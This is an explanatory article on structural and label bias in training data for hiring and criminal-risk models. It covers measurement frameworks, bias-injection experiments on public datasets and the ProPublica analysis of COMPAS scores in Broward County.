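# Structural Bias in Training Data for Hiring and Criminal Justice Systems, and How It Is Measured

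## What structural bias in training data is

Machine-learning systems rank job applicants for employers and estimate for judges and parole boards how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They derive their rules from training data, which consists of records of past hiring, policing and court decisions. Structural bias is a distortion that makes those records less accurate for some groups than for others. A system trained on such records learns the distortion too.

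"Truth" here means the quality a decision should rest on, such as a worker's ability or whether a person will offend. These qualities are called constructs, and nobody can observe them directly. Employers see ratings and years of experience instead, and courts see arrests. Structural bias lies in the gap between the construct and these records.

Some authors use "structural bias" differently. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists it as another name for historical bias, meaning inequality that exists in the world before anyone records it. The narrower sense comes from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), by the computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. Even critics of their account call it highly influential.

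### How a system learns from records

An employer might have 10,000 old applications to train a hiring system on. Each one has features, such as a degree or years in the trade, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the system should predict, here "hired" or "not hired". The simplest way to learn from these records is to count. If the employer hired 40 of the 100 past applicants who had a certain degree and five years' experience, the next applicant with both gets a score of 0.40. Real applications have too many features for counting to work, so the program gives each feature a weight, adds the weights into a score, compares the score with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many passes, the weights reproduce the old decisions about as well as they can, and the employer uses them to score new applicants.

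A court's risk tool works the same way. (The best known in the United States is COMPAS, a commercial product.) The file might list defendants with their ages, charges and prior arrests, and the label might be whether police arrested them again within two years. If police rearrested 30 of 100 young defendants with three prior arrests, the tool gives the next such defendant a score of 0.30.

In both cases, training reduces the model's error in predicting the label, without measuring actual ability or offending. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) point out in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that criminal risk tools are meant to predict future behaviour, but their builders typically have only arrests or convictions to train on. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) write in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that reliable data exist on who gets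 arrested but not on who commits crimes. A dataset has label bias when the errors in its labels fall more heavily on one group.

The groups at issue are mostly those that the law singles out. Race, sex and age are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law limits unequal treatment. Deleting the column for sex does not delete the information, because other features carry it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, give the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which can reveal it in combination. A feature or set of features that gives away a protected attribute is a proxy. (Many authors also call arrest a "proxy" for crime, which is a different matter: there the word means a measurement that stands in for a construct.)

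The base rate is the share of a group that has a given label in the data. The selection rate is the share that receives the favourable decision, and the impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If an employer interviews 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the selection rates are 30% and 18%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.6. This is below the 0.8 minimum in the four-fifths rule, a US guideline described in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018).

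Two further measures use the label as well as the decision. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flagged as likely to have it. Calibration means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. Any fault in the label affects both measures. In a rearrest tool, for example, a "false" positive is a flagged person whom police did not arrest again, but who may or may not have offended. An outcome audit applies such measures to a system's scores or decisions, while a dataset audit examines the data itself, before or apart from any model.

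### Three spaces and group skew

Friedler and colleagues describe a decision using three spaces. Each space is a set of people with a distance between every two of them, which is small when the two are alike for the task at hand. The construct space holds people as they really are with respect to the task, the observed space holds what someone measured about them, and the decision space holds the outcomes. In their hiring example, the construct is an applicant's knowledge of the job, the observation is years of experience, and the decision concerns predicted productivity. In their recidivism example, a family history of crime stands in for a person's propensity to commit crime. The algorithm works only from the observed space to the decision space, so any errors between construct and observation occur before it is used.

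Going wrong means that distances change. Two applicants may know a job equally well while one has ten recorded years and the other three, and the file then places them far apart. If such errors strike at random, they are ordinary noise, for which statisticians have ordinary remedies. Structural bias exists when the errors shift whole groups relative to each other. Friedler and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call group skew:

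group skew = between-group distance ÷ within-group distance

Both quantities compare the construct space with the observed space. The between-group distance treats each group as a single point and measures how much the spacing of those points changed, averaged over the pairs of groups. The within-group distance measures how much the spacing among a group's own members changed, averaged over the groups. (Both use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches two sets of points so as to preserve their internal distances as well as possible and then measures the remaining mismatch.) The file has structural bias when the ratio exceeds a threshold that the analyst sets.

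In an invented example, three men have true abilities of 4, 5 and 6, and so do three women. Interviewers take two points off every woman, so the women score 2, 3 and 4. The groups are now two points apart, but the spacing within each group is unchanged. Within-group distortion is therefore zero, and group skew, which divides between-group distortion by within-group distortion, is undefined. Friedler and colleagues deal with this by shifting every point slightly at random, which makes the ratio defined and very large. They call the situation unlikely, although a flat penalty on one group is about the simplest form of discrimination imaginable. If the interviewers also make random errors in everyone's marks, within-group distortion grows and group skew falls, even if women still lose two points on average. Group skew therefore measures distortion between groups relative to ordinary error, not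 how much a group loses.

Friedler and colleagues use the same ratio, taken between the observed space and the decision space, to define direct discrimination, which is the bias that the decision procedure adds. A system that adds no bias can still pass on all the structural bias in its data.

An auditor cannot compute structural bias in this sense from a dataset alone, because the dataset contains only half of what must be compared. Metrics computed from datasets alone can only measure it indirectly.

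### Two assumptions about a recorded gap

Suppose a firm labels 60% of its men and 45% of its women as good performers. Interpreting the 15-point gap requires information that the firm's data does not contain, and Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions that people make in its place.

"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the construct space and the observed space are essentially the same, so the distance between any two people changes by at most a very small amount from one to the other. If so, the men do perform better, by about as much as the file indicates. "We're all equal" is the assumption that all groups look nearly alike in the construct space, so the gap comes from how the data was recorded. On a second reading, which is mathematically the same, the groups may well differ today, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of a neighbourhood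 school, and the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not.

Each assumption supports a different remedy. If the record is accurate, an employer who treats people with similar records alike is treating similar people alike. If the groups are equal, a procedure that gives them similar overall results avoids discrimination. Each remedy fails under the other assumption. Friedler and colleagues show that equal results work against the group that does better at the task when the groups really differ. If only the records differ, following them penalises people for having been badly measured.

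Structural bias can widen an existing gap, so the truth can lie between the two extremes. Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. They propose a number, α, for the fraction of the recorded gap that a gap in the construct accounts for. "We're all equal" sets α to 0, and "what you see is what you get" implies that it is 1. If α were 0.4 in the firm's file, a gap in the construct would account for 6 of the 15 points. Defining α does not help anyone find its value, but it turns a disagreement about worldviews into one about a quantity.

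In *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, Poe and El Mestari (2023) reject the construct-space framework entirely. They argue that the construct space is unknowable by definition, so anyone who concludes that observation created a gap has assumed the conclusion. They add that a gap in a representative sample may reflect a gap in the population, and that decision-makers may care about a specific standard, such as loan default, rather than an abstract one, such as creditworthiness.

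That last point has some force where a court can observe the outcome directly, such as whether released defendants come to their hearings. It has much less force where the label is arrest, since a judge worried about public safety cares about offending whether or not police make an arrest. The complaint about unknowability also applies to anyone who takes a recorded gap at face value, because they too are making a claim about the construct.

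### Where bias enters

The simplest way for bias to enter training data is through accurate records of real inequality. If employers long kept a group out of a trade, its members have fewer years of experience, and the data correctly records this. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call this historical bias and stress that it arises even with perfect measurement and sampling. Whether it also counts as structural bias depends on the construct, meaning the quality the data is supposed to measure. The record is accurate for an employer who wants current knowledge of the job, but it understates the group for one who wants potential. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) uses the term "life's bias" for the process by which unjust conditions turn similar potential at birth into different realised abilities. An auditor therefore cannot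 tell whether a correct record is biased in this sense without first settling what the decision should be based on.

The three-space account best fits mismeasured outcomes and features. Suresh and Guttag describe a company that counts errors at several factories and watches one of them more closely. The company records more errors there, even if the workers are equally careful, and can then use the higher count to justify watching that factory even more closely. Arrests similarly depend on where the police are.

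The distortion affects features as well as labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up a given record there, so that person has probably offended less, if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour. A model trained on arrests would rate the same person as the higher risk, because living there raises the chance of another arrest. The researchers tested this on synthetic data, where they knew everyone's true behaviour. Adding neighbourhood to a model that used prior arrests improved its predictions of future arrests but worsened its predictions of future offending, as long as neighbourhood had only a weak influence on behaviour. With a stronger influence, adding neighbourhood can improve predictions of offending too. The researchers could not determine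 which case holds in practice, because their real data, 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, recorded only rearrests and they had to simulate the offending.

An unrepresentative sample is a different problem, and more data can fix it. Suresh and Guttag describe a hypothetical medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women because its training data includes too few women. The model improves when she adds more female patients. Her co-worker has a model that evaluates applicants for technician jobs. It was trained on human ratings, and it gives women low scores. Adding many more women to the data doesn't change this, because the new ratings come from the same source as the old ones.

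Finally, outcomes may be missing for some people. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data that record an outcome only for people who received a certain decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. The data can show whether a defendant released on bail came to trial or committed another crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Hiring data have the same gap. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of résumé screening, used data that covered the demographics of all applicants but recorded offers and hires only for those the firm had interviewed.

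*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that whether a system learns prejudice from a prejudiced selector's records depends on the label it is trained to predict. Suppose managers dislike a group and hire its members only when they are outstanding in some way that the file does not record. Those hires then perform better than their recorded qualifications would predict. A system trained on the performance of hired staff therefore scores the whole group generously, and the more prejudiced the managers were, the more generous the scores. By contrast, a system trained on the managers' hiring decisions copies the prejudice. A system trained on performance can also copy it if whoever builds the file enters every rejected applicant as a failure. The generous scores also require unbiased measurement of performance, which is hard to ensure if the same managers write the reviews.

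### Two worlds with the same file

Differences in offending and differences in police recording can produce the same data. In an invented town, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the police keep a file of offenders. In world 1, 200 people in each group offend, but police record 30% of offenders in group A and 60% in group B. In world 2, 200 people in group A and 400 in group B offend, and police record 30% of offenders in both groups. In both worlds, the file lists 60 people from group A and 120 from group B.

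| | World 1, group A | World 1, group B | World 2, group A | World 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Share of offenders recorded | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Records in the file | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Offenders without a record | 140 | 80 | 140 | 280 |

Both worlds produce 60 records for group A and 120 for group B. If the other columns of the file also match, no test on the file alone can tell the two worlds apart, because the test would have the same input in both. The number of records equals the number of offenders times the share recorded, and the file contains only the product. It therefore can't even show which group has more offenders. If group A had 300 offenders and a recording rate of 20%, and group B had 150 offenders and a rate of 80%, the file would still contain 60 and 120 records.

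World 1 is a case of "we're all equal". World 2 looks like "what you see is what you get", but only in the ratio between the groups. The file correctly shows twice as many offenders in group B, but the gap is 6 percentage points in the file and 20 in the town. If recording misses the same share of offenders in every group, the gap shrinks and the ratio stays the same. Yeom and Tschantz's α, which uses differences, would be above 3 here, outside their allowed range of 0 to 1.

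If a system trained on the file can infer group membership, it will give members of group B an average risk score of 12% and members of group A 6%. The system passes a calibration check in both worlds, because 12% of the people with a score of 12% do have a record. The false positive rate is no more reliable, because it counts all 880 people in group B without a record as non-offenders, when 80 of them offended in world 1 and 280 in world 2.

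The missing quantity has to come from outside the data. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) reaches the same result for reports of harm. Estimating a group's true rate of harm from its reports requires knowing or assuming how likely its members are to report harm, both truly and falsely, and the reports do not directly provide that information. Sometimes another source does. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of speeding tickets that estimated actual speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that ticketing still varied between neighbourhoods after accounting for speeding. In the invented town, a reliable estimate of the share of offenders whom police record in each group would be enough to tell which world the file came from.

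## An experiment that put bias into datasets and tried to detect it

Numbers computed from a dataset alone measure structural bias only indirectly, so their usefulness depends on how well they predict whether a system trained on that data will be unfair. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by adding known amounts of bias to public datasets, training models on the altered data, and checking which numbers changed.

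### Metrics computed from one table

Suppose 1,000 people applied to a firm, and its file looks like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 700 | 300 |
| Labelled "hired" | 210 | 45 |
| Base rate of "hired" | 30% | 15% |

The representation difference is the men's share of the file minus the women's, or (700 − 300) ÷ 1,000 = 0.40. It does not depend on the labels. The label-rate difference is the gap between the two base rates, 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and the label-rate ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5. This ratio has the same form as the impact ratio, and here it equals the hiring managers' impact ratio because the labels are their decisions.

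Early practice was to compute one such figure and compare it with a threshold. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this rudimentary because a gap can also come from chance. In this file, the standard 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.15 runs from about 0.10 to 0.20, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many applicants and similar rates, the interval would include zero.

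A representation difference of 0.40 is hard to interpret without knowing who could have applied. Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez (2025), in *Demographic Benchmarking*, therefore measure divergence from a reference population. (All three work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits.) They subtract each group's actual share from its expected share. If women make up 40% of the trade's workforce but 30% of the firm's file, women are 10 points below their expected share and men are 10 points above theirs, so the absolute differences add up to 0.20. A normalised version divides each difference by the group's expected share and averages the results, which here gives (0.10 ÷ 0.40 + 0.10 ÷ 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.21. This gives more weight to shortfalls in small groups.

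The result depends heavily on the reference. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared published figures for three hiring tools with census counts of people aged 16 and over. Asian men were about 35% of the candidates in one tool's figures, compared with 7% of that population in New York City and 3% in the United States. The kinds of jobs on each platform might explain such a difference, in which case the census is the wrong reference. Zero divergence from the reference also does not guarantee a good model. Suresh and Guttag point out that a model will probably be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population, even if the sample is perfectly representative.

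A single subtraction can't compare groups when a label has more than two values, such as a rating from 1 to 5, so *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compares the groups' whole label distributions. One of its metrics is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other.

An employer may reply that the men were better qualified. A conditional metric checks this by comparing men and women who share some legitimate feature. Suppose 280 of the men and 30 of the women hold a trade certificate, and the firm hired 60% of the holders and 10% of everyone else, regardless of sex. It would then have hired the 210 men and 45 women in the table. The label-rate difference is still 0.15 overall, but it is zero among holders and among non-holders. This clears the firm only if the job needs the certificate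 and women had a fair chance to earn one. Otherwise, conditioning on the certificate hides the bias.

### How the experiment worked

Ceccon and colleagues used seven datasets, none of which contains hiring decisions. Adult, taken from the 1994 US census, has a label for whether a person earned more than $50,000. COMPAS has a label for whether a defendant reoffended within two years. The other tables cover violent crime in US communities (Crime), employment (Folktables) and German bank loans. The last two datasets contain medical images, one of chest X-rays and the other of skin conditions. The researchers named an advantaged and a disadvantaged group in each dataset. They used Adult twice, once for gender and once for marital status, which makes eight comparisons.

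They then altered the training data in three ways. To create underrepresentation, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. In the firm's file, removing 80% of the women would leave 60 of them and raise the representation difference to 0.84, but the women's base rate would stay near 15%. To create label bias, they flipped 20%, 80% or all of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable. Flipping 20% in the firm's file would relabel 9 of the 45 hired women as rejected and cut the women's base rate to 12%. To weaken the proxies, they deleted features one at a time, starting with the one most closely correlated with the protected attribute.

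The models were trained for accuracy, with no correction for fairness. The results below are averages over ten runs, using logistic regression (a weighted sum of features converted into a probability) for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

The researchers set aside the test data before adding bias to the rest. If they had flipped labels in the test data too, a model that rejected a qualified woman would often have been scored as correct because its decision matched her false label. Their main measure was the gap in true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable label who also get the favourable outcome from the model. If a model accepts 80% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women, the gap is 0.20.

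### Removing people and flipping labels

| Gap in true positive rates | No added bias | 80% of group removed | All removed | 20% of labels flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult (marital status) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime (race) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
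| Folktables (race) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German loans (age) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays (gender) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin images (skin type) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing members of a group from the training data usually had little effect on the gap. On COMPAS, it went from 0.17 to 0.16 when all Black defendants were removed. On Adult (gender), removing 80% of the women had little effect, and the gap jumped to 0.21 only when all of them were removed. The only other statistically significant increase was on chest X-rays. For marital status, the gap shrank.

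Flipping labels had a much larger effect. On Adult (gender), flipping a fifth of the women's favourable labels raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as deleting all the women's records did. The true positive rate for women fell from 0.53 to 0.40, while the rate for men stayed at 0.61. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasises underrepresentation in training data and that label bias matters more. *Biased Heritage* (2025) offers some independent support from an experiment with face images, in which measures of model bias responded more strongly to labels skewed by group than to skewed group sizes.

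Removing records and flipping labels are not quite comparable, though, because removal leaves the remaining records as accurate as before, while each flipped label trains the model on a wrong answer. Real gaps in records are also less random than subsampling. A firm that recruits only at certain colleges, for example, misses women who may differ from those in its records. The removals show only that these models lose little when a group's sample gets smaller but stays typical of the group.

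The COMPAS row also needs care, because a gap between groups is hard to interpret without the rates behind it. With every favourable label flipped, the gap was 0.15, slightly lower than at the start, but the true positive rate had fallen from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white ones. The favourable label here means no reoffence, so the model was marking most people in both groups as future offenders. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, marked everyone as a future offender, and its gap was exactly zero.

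The researchers also combined the two kinds of bias. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of the labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of training entirely than when it was included. They suggest that omission may be preferable when labels are biased in this way, but the evidence is weak. For Crime, omission reduced the gap by 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Only marital status shows a reduction well above its standard deviation (0.13 against 0.06), and there omission helped even without flipped labels.

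### Why strong proxies make label bias worse

A model without a column for sex can penalise women as a group only to the extent that its other features indicate who is a woman. To measure this, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features and computed its area under the curve (AUC).

The AUC measures how well a classifier ranks. Here, it is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for "is a woman" than a randomly chosen man. If two women score 0.9 and 0.4 and two men score 0.6 and 0.2, the woman scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

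The AUC was 0.93 for Adult (gender) and at least 0.98 for Adult (marital status), Crime and the chest X-rays. These four also had the largest gaps when all labels were flipped. COMPAS and Folktables had AUCs of 0.69 and 0.68, and flipping labels did not change their gaps significantly.

When the other features are weak proxies for group membership, labels biased against one group harm both groups, as happened on COMPAS. Suppose half the applicants with a certain set of qualifications are men and half are women, and 55% of each group deserve the favourable label. Flipping 20% of the women's favourable labels lowers their recorded rate to 44%. If other features reveal sex, the model will score these men at 0.55 and these women at 0.44, and a cut-off of 0.50 rejects only the women. If no feature reveals sex, the model scores everyone at the average, 0.495, and the cut-off rejects the men too.

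Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, turn this into a formula. Suppose the people who rate applicants add *b* points on average to every man's score and take *b* points off every woman's, whatever their qualifications. A model that predicts those scores as well as possible will treat male and female versions of the same application differently by

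baseline difference + 2*b* × (change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male)

The baseline is the difference the model would show if it had been trained on the original scores. Proxies for gender determine the term in brackets. It is 0 if the features contain no information about gender, in which case the model reproduces none of the added bias, and 1 if they identify gender perfectly, in which case the model reproduces all 2*b* points.

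They estimated the bracket from 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They left out the gender field and converted each application's text into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent its content. Then they had language models rewrite the applications with different names, pronouns and other gender cues. The estimated probability changed by 0.91 on average, so a model using these embeddings would reproduce about nine-tenths of any such bias in the scores. A classifier predicted the applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996.

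Even a model trained on the original scores rated the male versions 0.64 points lower, give or take 0.56. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that correlates with gender, so the model used gender cues as a proxy for it. The difference almost disappeared with a broader set of features. A model can therefore treat matched applicants differently even when its labels are unbiased, so an auditor who finds such a difference still has to establish its cause.

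Removing proxies reduces the harm from label bias. On both Adult (gender) and Folktables, Ceccon and colleagues found that flipped labels widened the gap less as they removed the features that most revealed group membership. The effect was larger on Adult. But those features may also contain legitimate information. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns against erasing all trace of group membership when the outcome is more common in one group than another, because this also erases useful information and makes the model less accurate. Isley and colleagues instead chose features by relevance. They had language models score each application on hundreds of expert-defined criteria, such as past coursework and work experience. Models trained on these scores produced smaller group disparities and selected better-qualified students, as judged by the original admissions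 scores.

### Detecting bias from the dataset alone

A firm that wants to check its own dataset for bias has no clean test data. In the second half of their study, Ceccon and colleagues recreated this situation by drawing the training and test data from the same altered dataset, then looked for measures that would still detect the bias. They used the representation difference to detect underrepresentation, the AUC for predicting the protected attribute to detect proxies, and a new measure they built, the separation difference, to detect label bias.

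The idea behind it is that biased labels make it harder for a model to separate the favourable from the unfavourable cases in the group they affect. The separation difference compares AUCs in two ways and averages the results:

separation difference = (cross-group difference + within-group difference) ÷ 2

The cross-group difference is the probability that a hired man outranks a rejected woman, minus the probability that a hired woman outranks a rejected man. The within-group difference is the AUC among men minus the AUC among women. If hired men outrank rejected women in 90% of pairs and hired women outrank rejected men in 70%, the cross-group difference is 0.20. If the AUC is 0.82 among men and 0.76 among women, the within-group difference is 0.06. With these two values, the separation difference is 0.13.

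Each of the three measures rose with the type of bias it was meant to detect and stayed nearly flat when the researchers added another type. The exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference barely moved even when they flipped almost all the favourable labels.

Flips of this kind are easy to detect because they make a group's labels erratic, but prejudice can be consistent. For example, an employer might hire every man scoring at least 60 on a test and every woman scoring at least 80. If the file contains strong proxies for sex, a good enough model can reproduce this rule exactly. It then ranks every hired applicant above every rejected one, so all four AUCs equal 1 and the separation difference is zero. If there are no proxies, a model that ranks by test score will place a rejected woman with 75 above a hired man with 65, but never a rejected man above a hired woman. The separation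 difference is then negative, which is supposed to mean that the labels are less reliable for men. A low value therefore doesn't rule out label bias, and a high value can occur without it if the features describe one group's work less well.

Ceccon and colleagues combine the three measures into a short description of a dataset, the Data Bias Profile, and demonstrate it on two cases. Adult (marital status) has strong proxies and a high separation difference, and a model trained on it produced very unequal results. Deleting the feature most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the inequality. Folktables scores low on both measures, its model's results were less unequal, and the same deletion made hardly any difference. This is encouraging, but two cases are too few to tell how often a profile would mislead. They present the profile as a proof of concept for comparing datasets and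 set no thresholds for acceptable bias. They concede that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

### Bias that the test data shares

The same difficulty affects the injection experiment. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets "unbiased", but a footnote explains that these are only random samples of the original datasets. The data behind the "no added bias" column may therefore already be biased. If the police records behind COMPAS missed more offences in one group than in another, the test labels have the same fault. The experiment measures the effect of adding bias to whatever bias the data already had.

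Suppose 90 of the 300 women in the firm's file deserved to be hired, the same 30% as among the men, but the managers hired only 45. If a model picks exactly those 45 women and the 210 hired men, a test that uses the managers' labels gives a true positive rate of 100% for both groups. This hides the model's actual rate for women, which is 50%, because the test counts the other 45 women who deserved to be hired as correct rejections.

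*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect" and measures it on outlining regions in images, a task where clean labels exist. On a collection of face photographs, when the level of corruption in one group's labels was raised from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups appeared to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels. Measured against clean labels, it grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

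Better algorithms for finding bad labels don't remove the problem. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes a method that takes the test cases a model gets wrong and traces the errors to the training examples that most influenced them. The method was tested on digits and chest X-rays whose labels had been flipped on purpose. In a real dataset, it can start from the right cases only if the test labels are reliable.

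A second, more accurate label helps. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) use a dataset on 856 school pupils that contains both people's guesses about how each pupil would do and the actual results. They train models on the guesses and test them on the results, which are probably much less biased, though not free of bias. Datasets like this are rare and often small. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several possible labels and compare them before choosing one.

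### When a group's share of the data matters

Other experiments have found that underrepresentation can cause harm. During training, each group influences the model's weights in proportion to its share of the examples. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) shows this in automated scoring of English learners' work, where high-scoring learners are such a tiny part of the data that errors on their work have little effect on what the model learns.

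Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, varied the groups' shares while keeping the total number of examples fixed. In a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, overall error rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% of the training data. In a set of skin images, it rose when patients aged 55 and over fell below 20%. On Adult, which they also tested, group shares mattered much less. They summarise the pattern with a formula for a group's error:

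error ≈ *A* ÷ (examples from the group)^*p* + *B* ÷ (all examples)^*q* + *C*

*A*, *B*, *C*, *p* and *q* are numbers fitted to each dataset. For the animal photographs the second term was about zero, so pictures of vehicles did not help the model with animals. The second term dominated for Adult, so training on men's records did much to help the model predict women's incomes. Rolf and colleagues caution that the fitted numbers are unstable, but the contrast fits the small effect of removing most of the women from Adult.

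Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict which case applies. They trained models to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. A model trained on digits in only one colour did just as well on another colour, but a model trained only on digits below 5 did badly on the higher ones. This is because a model that has learned to ignore colour internally represents red and green sevens almost identically, while its representations of a 3 and a 7 remain distinct.

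The same pattern held on real data. The more separately a model represented two groups with the same label, the more its accuracy depended on their shares of the training data. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had trained on them. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by imaging procedure or view raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. This largely agrees with the injection results for demographic groups, at least in medical images. In hiring, the comparable risk would be to a group whose records show ability differently, for example through unpaid work or after a career break.

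Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups for testing, where it is hardest to replace. For example, if the firm held back 10% of the applicants in its file for a test, as the researchers did with their tables, it would have only four or five hired women to test on. Changing the prediction for one of them would change the women's true positive rate by 20 points or more.

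## COMPAS and the Broward County file

One of the datasets in Ceccon and colleagues' experiment is named after COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk tool for US courts. Northpointe, now called equivant, makes the tool. Journalists assembled the dataset in 2016 to check the tool's scores, and researchers have trained their own models on it ever since.

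COMPAS starts with a questionnaire, which pretrial staff complete with the defendant, usually on the day of the jail booking or the day after. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported 137 questions, including some that staff answer from criminal records. Northpointe told the reporters that its formula uses factors such as education and employment, but kept the calculation secret. In its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), equivant objected to a journal article that described all 137 items as inputs to the risk score. The company said that most of them record a defendant's needs and are not used to calculate the score.

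The software gives each person three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of recidivism, violence and failing to appear in court. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Its guide for practitioners defines the target of the recidivism score as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment.

### How ProPublica built its file

Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation in the United States, used public records requests to obtain the COMPAS scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how they compared the scores with what happened over the next two years. They took criminal records from the county clerk's website, jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state, and matched them to the scores by name and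 date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

The economist Matias Barenstein writes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that the reporters began with 11,757 pretrial defendants. They left out the people with the last 756 identification numbers, for no reason Barenstein could establish, and another 670 whose case records they could not find. From the remaining 10,331, they built a smaller file of 7,214 people to measure rearrest within two years. Its label is whether police arrested the person for a new crime in that time.

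The Broward County file consists of scores that COMPAS had already produced and arrests that came afterwards, so it cannot be the data COMPAS learned from. Researchers often describe it that way, however. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, for example, call it the "COMPAS training dataset". Northpointe's actual development data are proprietary. Checking the scores in the file against later arrests is an outcome audit of COMPAS in one county. Checking the file's columns is a dataset audit, and its findings apply to models that other people train on the file, not to the unknown data behind COMPAS.

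### One table, two readings

ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest. The counts below, which Barenstein reproduces, leave out 1,064 people who were neither Black nor white.

| | Black, score 1–4 | Black, score 5–10 | White, score 1–4 | White, score 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest within two years | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

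ProPublica read the table by rows. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest, a false positive rate of 45%, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants, a rate of 23%. The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest whom COMPAS had given low scores, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. Both differences disadvantaged Black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against them.

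Northpointe read the table by columns, calculating the share of flagged defendants who had a new arrest, known as the positive predictive value (PPV). Among defendants with a score of 5 or more, the PPV was 63% for the 2,174 Black defendants and 59% for the 854 white defendants. By this measure, a flag predicted a new arrest nearly equally well for both groups, though it slightly overstated the risk of white defendants relative to Black defendants. Overall accuracy was also similar, at 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company rejected the conclusion of racial bias outright.

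Both sides did their arithmetic correctly. A defendant who will not get into trouble again has reason to care about the rows, because they give the chance that the tool flags such a person anyway. A judge has the score but does not yet know which row the defendant belongs to, so the columns are more useful to the judge.

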